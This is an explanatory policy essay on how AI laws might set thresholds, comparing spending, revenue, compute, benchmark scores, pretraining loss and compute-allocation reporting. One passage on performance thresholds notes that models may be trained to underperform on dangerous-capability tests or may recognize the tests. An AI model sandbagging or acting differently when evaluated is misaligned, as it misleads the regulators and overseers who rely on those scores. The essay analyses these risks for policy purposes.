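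Michigan's House Bill 4668 would set its thresholds by spending. It would apply to anyone who spent at least $100 million over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Cheaper chips wouldn't widen the bill's scope, because a company doesn't cross a spending threshold by getting more operations for the same money. The bill would also cover a company that trains many models just under 10²⁶ operations. But a given sum buys more ability every year as both chips and algorithms improve, so equally dangerous models would fall below a spending threshold even sooner than below a compute threshold. Accountants can also disagree about which costs belong to a model.

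Revenue, which California uses for its stricter duties, is easier to check than computing power. A revenue threshold spares universities and startups, and it stays the same as training becomes more efficient. But it misses well-funded laboratories that have little to sell yet, and it doesn't measure what a model can do.

Some proposals combine several tests. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, an initiative submitted to the state's Attorney General, lists a company's valuation, capital, research spending, revenue, number of employees and use of more than 10²⁶ operations. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do. A commission could adjust the compute figure by regulation. If a company needs to meet only some of the size tests, it can't avoid the law through efficient training alone, but a small developer would still fall outside it.

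A threshold on performance, such as a score on a test of hacking or other dangerous abilities, is the only kind that gains in efficiency can't undermine, because it concerns the ability itself. But the score depends on how much the tester spends, since reasoning models do better with more computation, as Cottier points out. Two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold. A law would have to fix the budget per task and set it well above what users spend today, because the same attempts will soon be much cheaper. Testing at ten times the current typical budget would allow for most of a year's price fall at Epoch AI's average rate. Scores could also be misleading if companies train a model to do badly on the tests, or if the model recognizes them.

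Pretraining loss measures performance without using tasks, by how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

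Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss figures in reply, and considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. A limit based on loss would cover a company that reached the frontier with unusually few operations, which a compute threshold can't do. But loss doesn't change when reinforcement learning makes a model better at science or programming, or when users pay for longer reasoning, so the limit would miss the kind of progress that Ord described.

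Regulators could also look at how a company uses all its computing instead of examining one model at a time. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion. A 10²⁶ training run costing $140 million would be about 1.4% of that, so a threshold on single runs leaves out nearly all of the company's computing.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips and publish how much computing goes to research on new abilities and how much to customers. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts the research share from 66% to 20%. They say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of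 AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute, along with how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

Such accounts would reveal a company that used huge amounts of inference to improve its next model. They wouldn't show how much the company got out of each chip, so research could speed up while still using 20% of the company's computing. They would also work only for companies that regulators already know about.

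California may stop basing some of its AI rules on size. Recommendations the state published in November 2026 include baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and use, and the power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Standards for all companies would cover small developers that fall below any threshold for revenue or computing power. They would do much less about an anonymous group that modifies a downloaded model on rented chips, because the state would first have to find the group.
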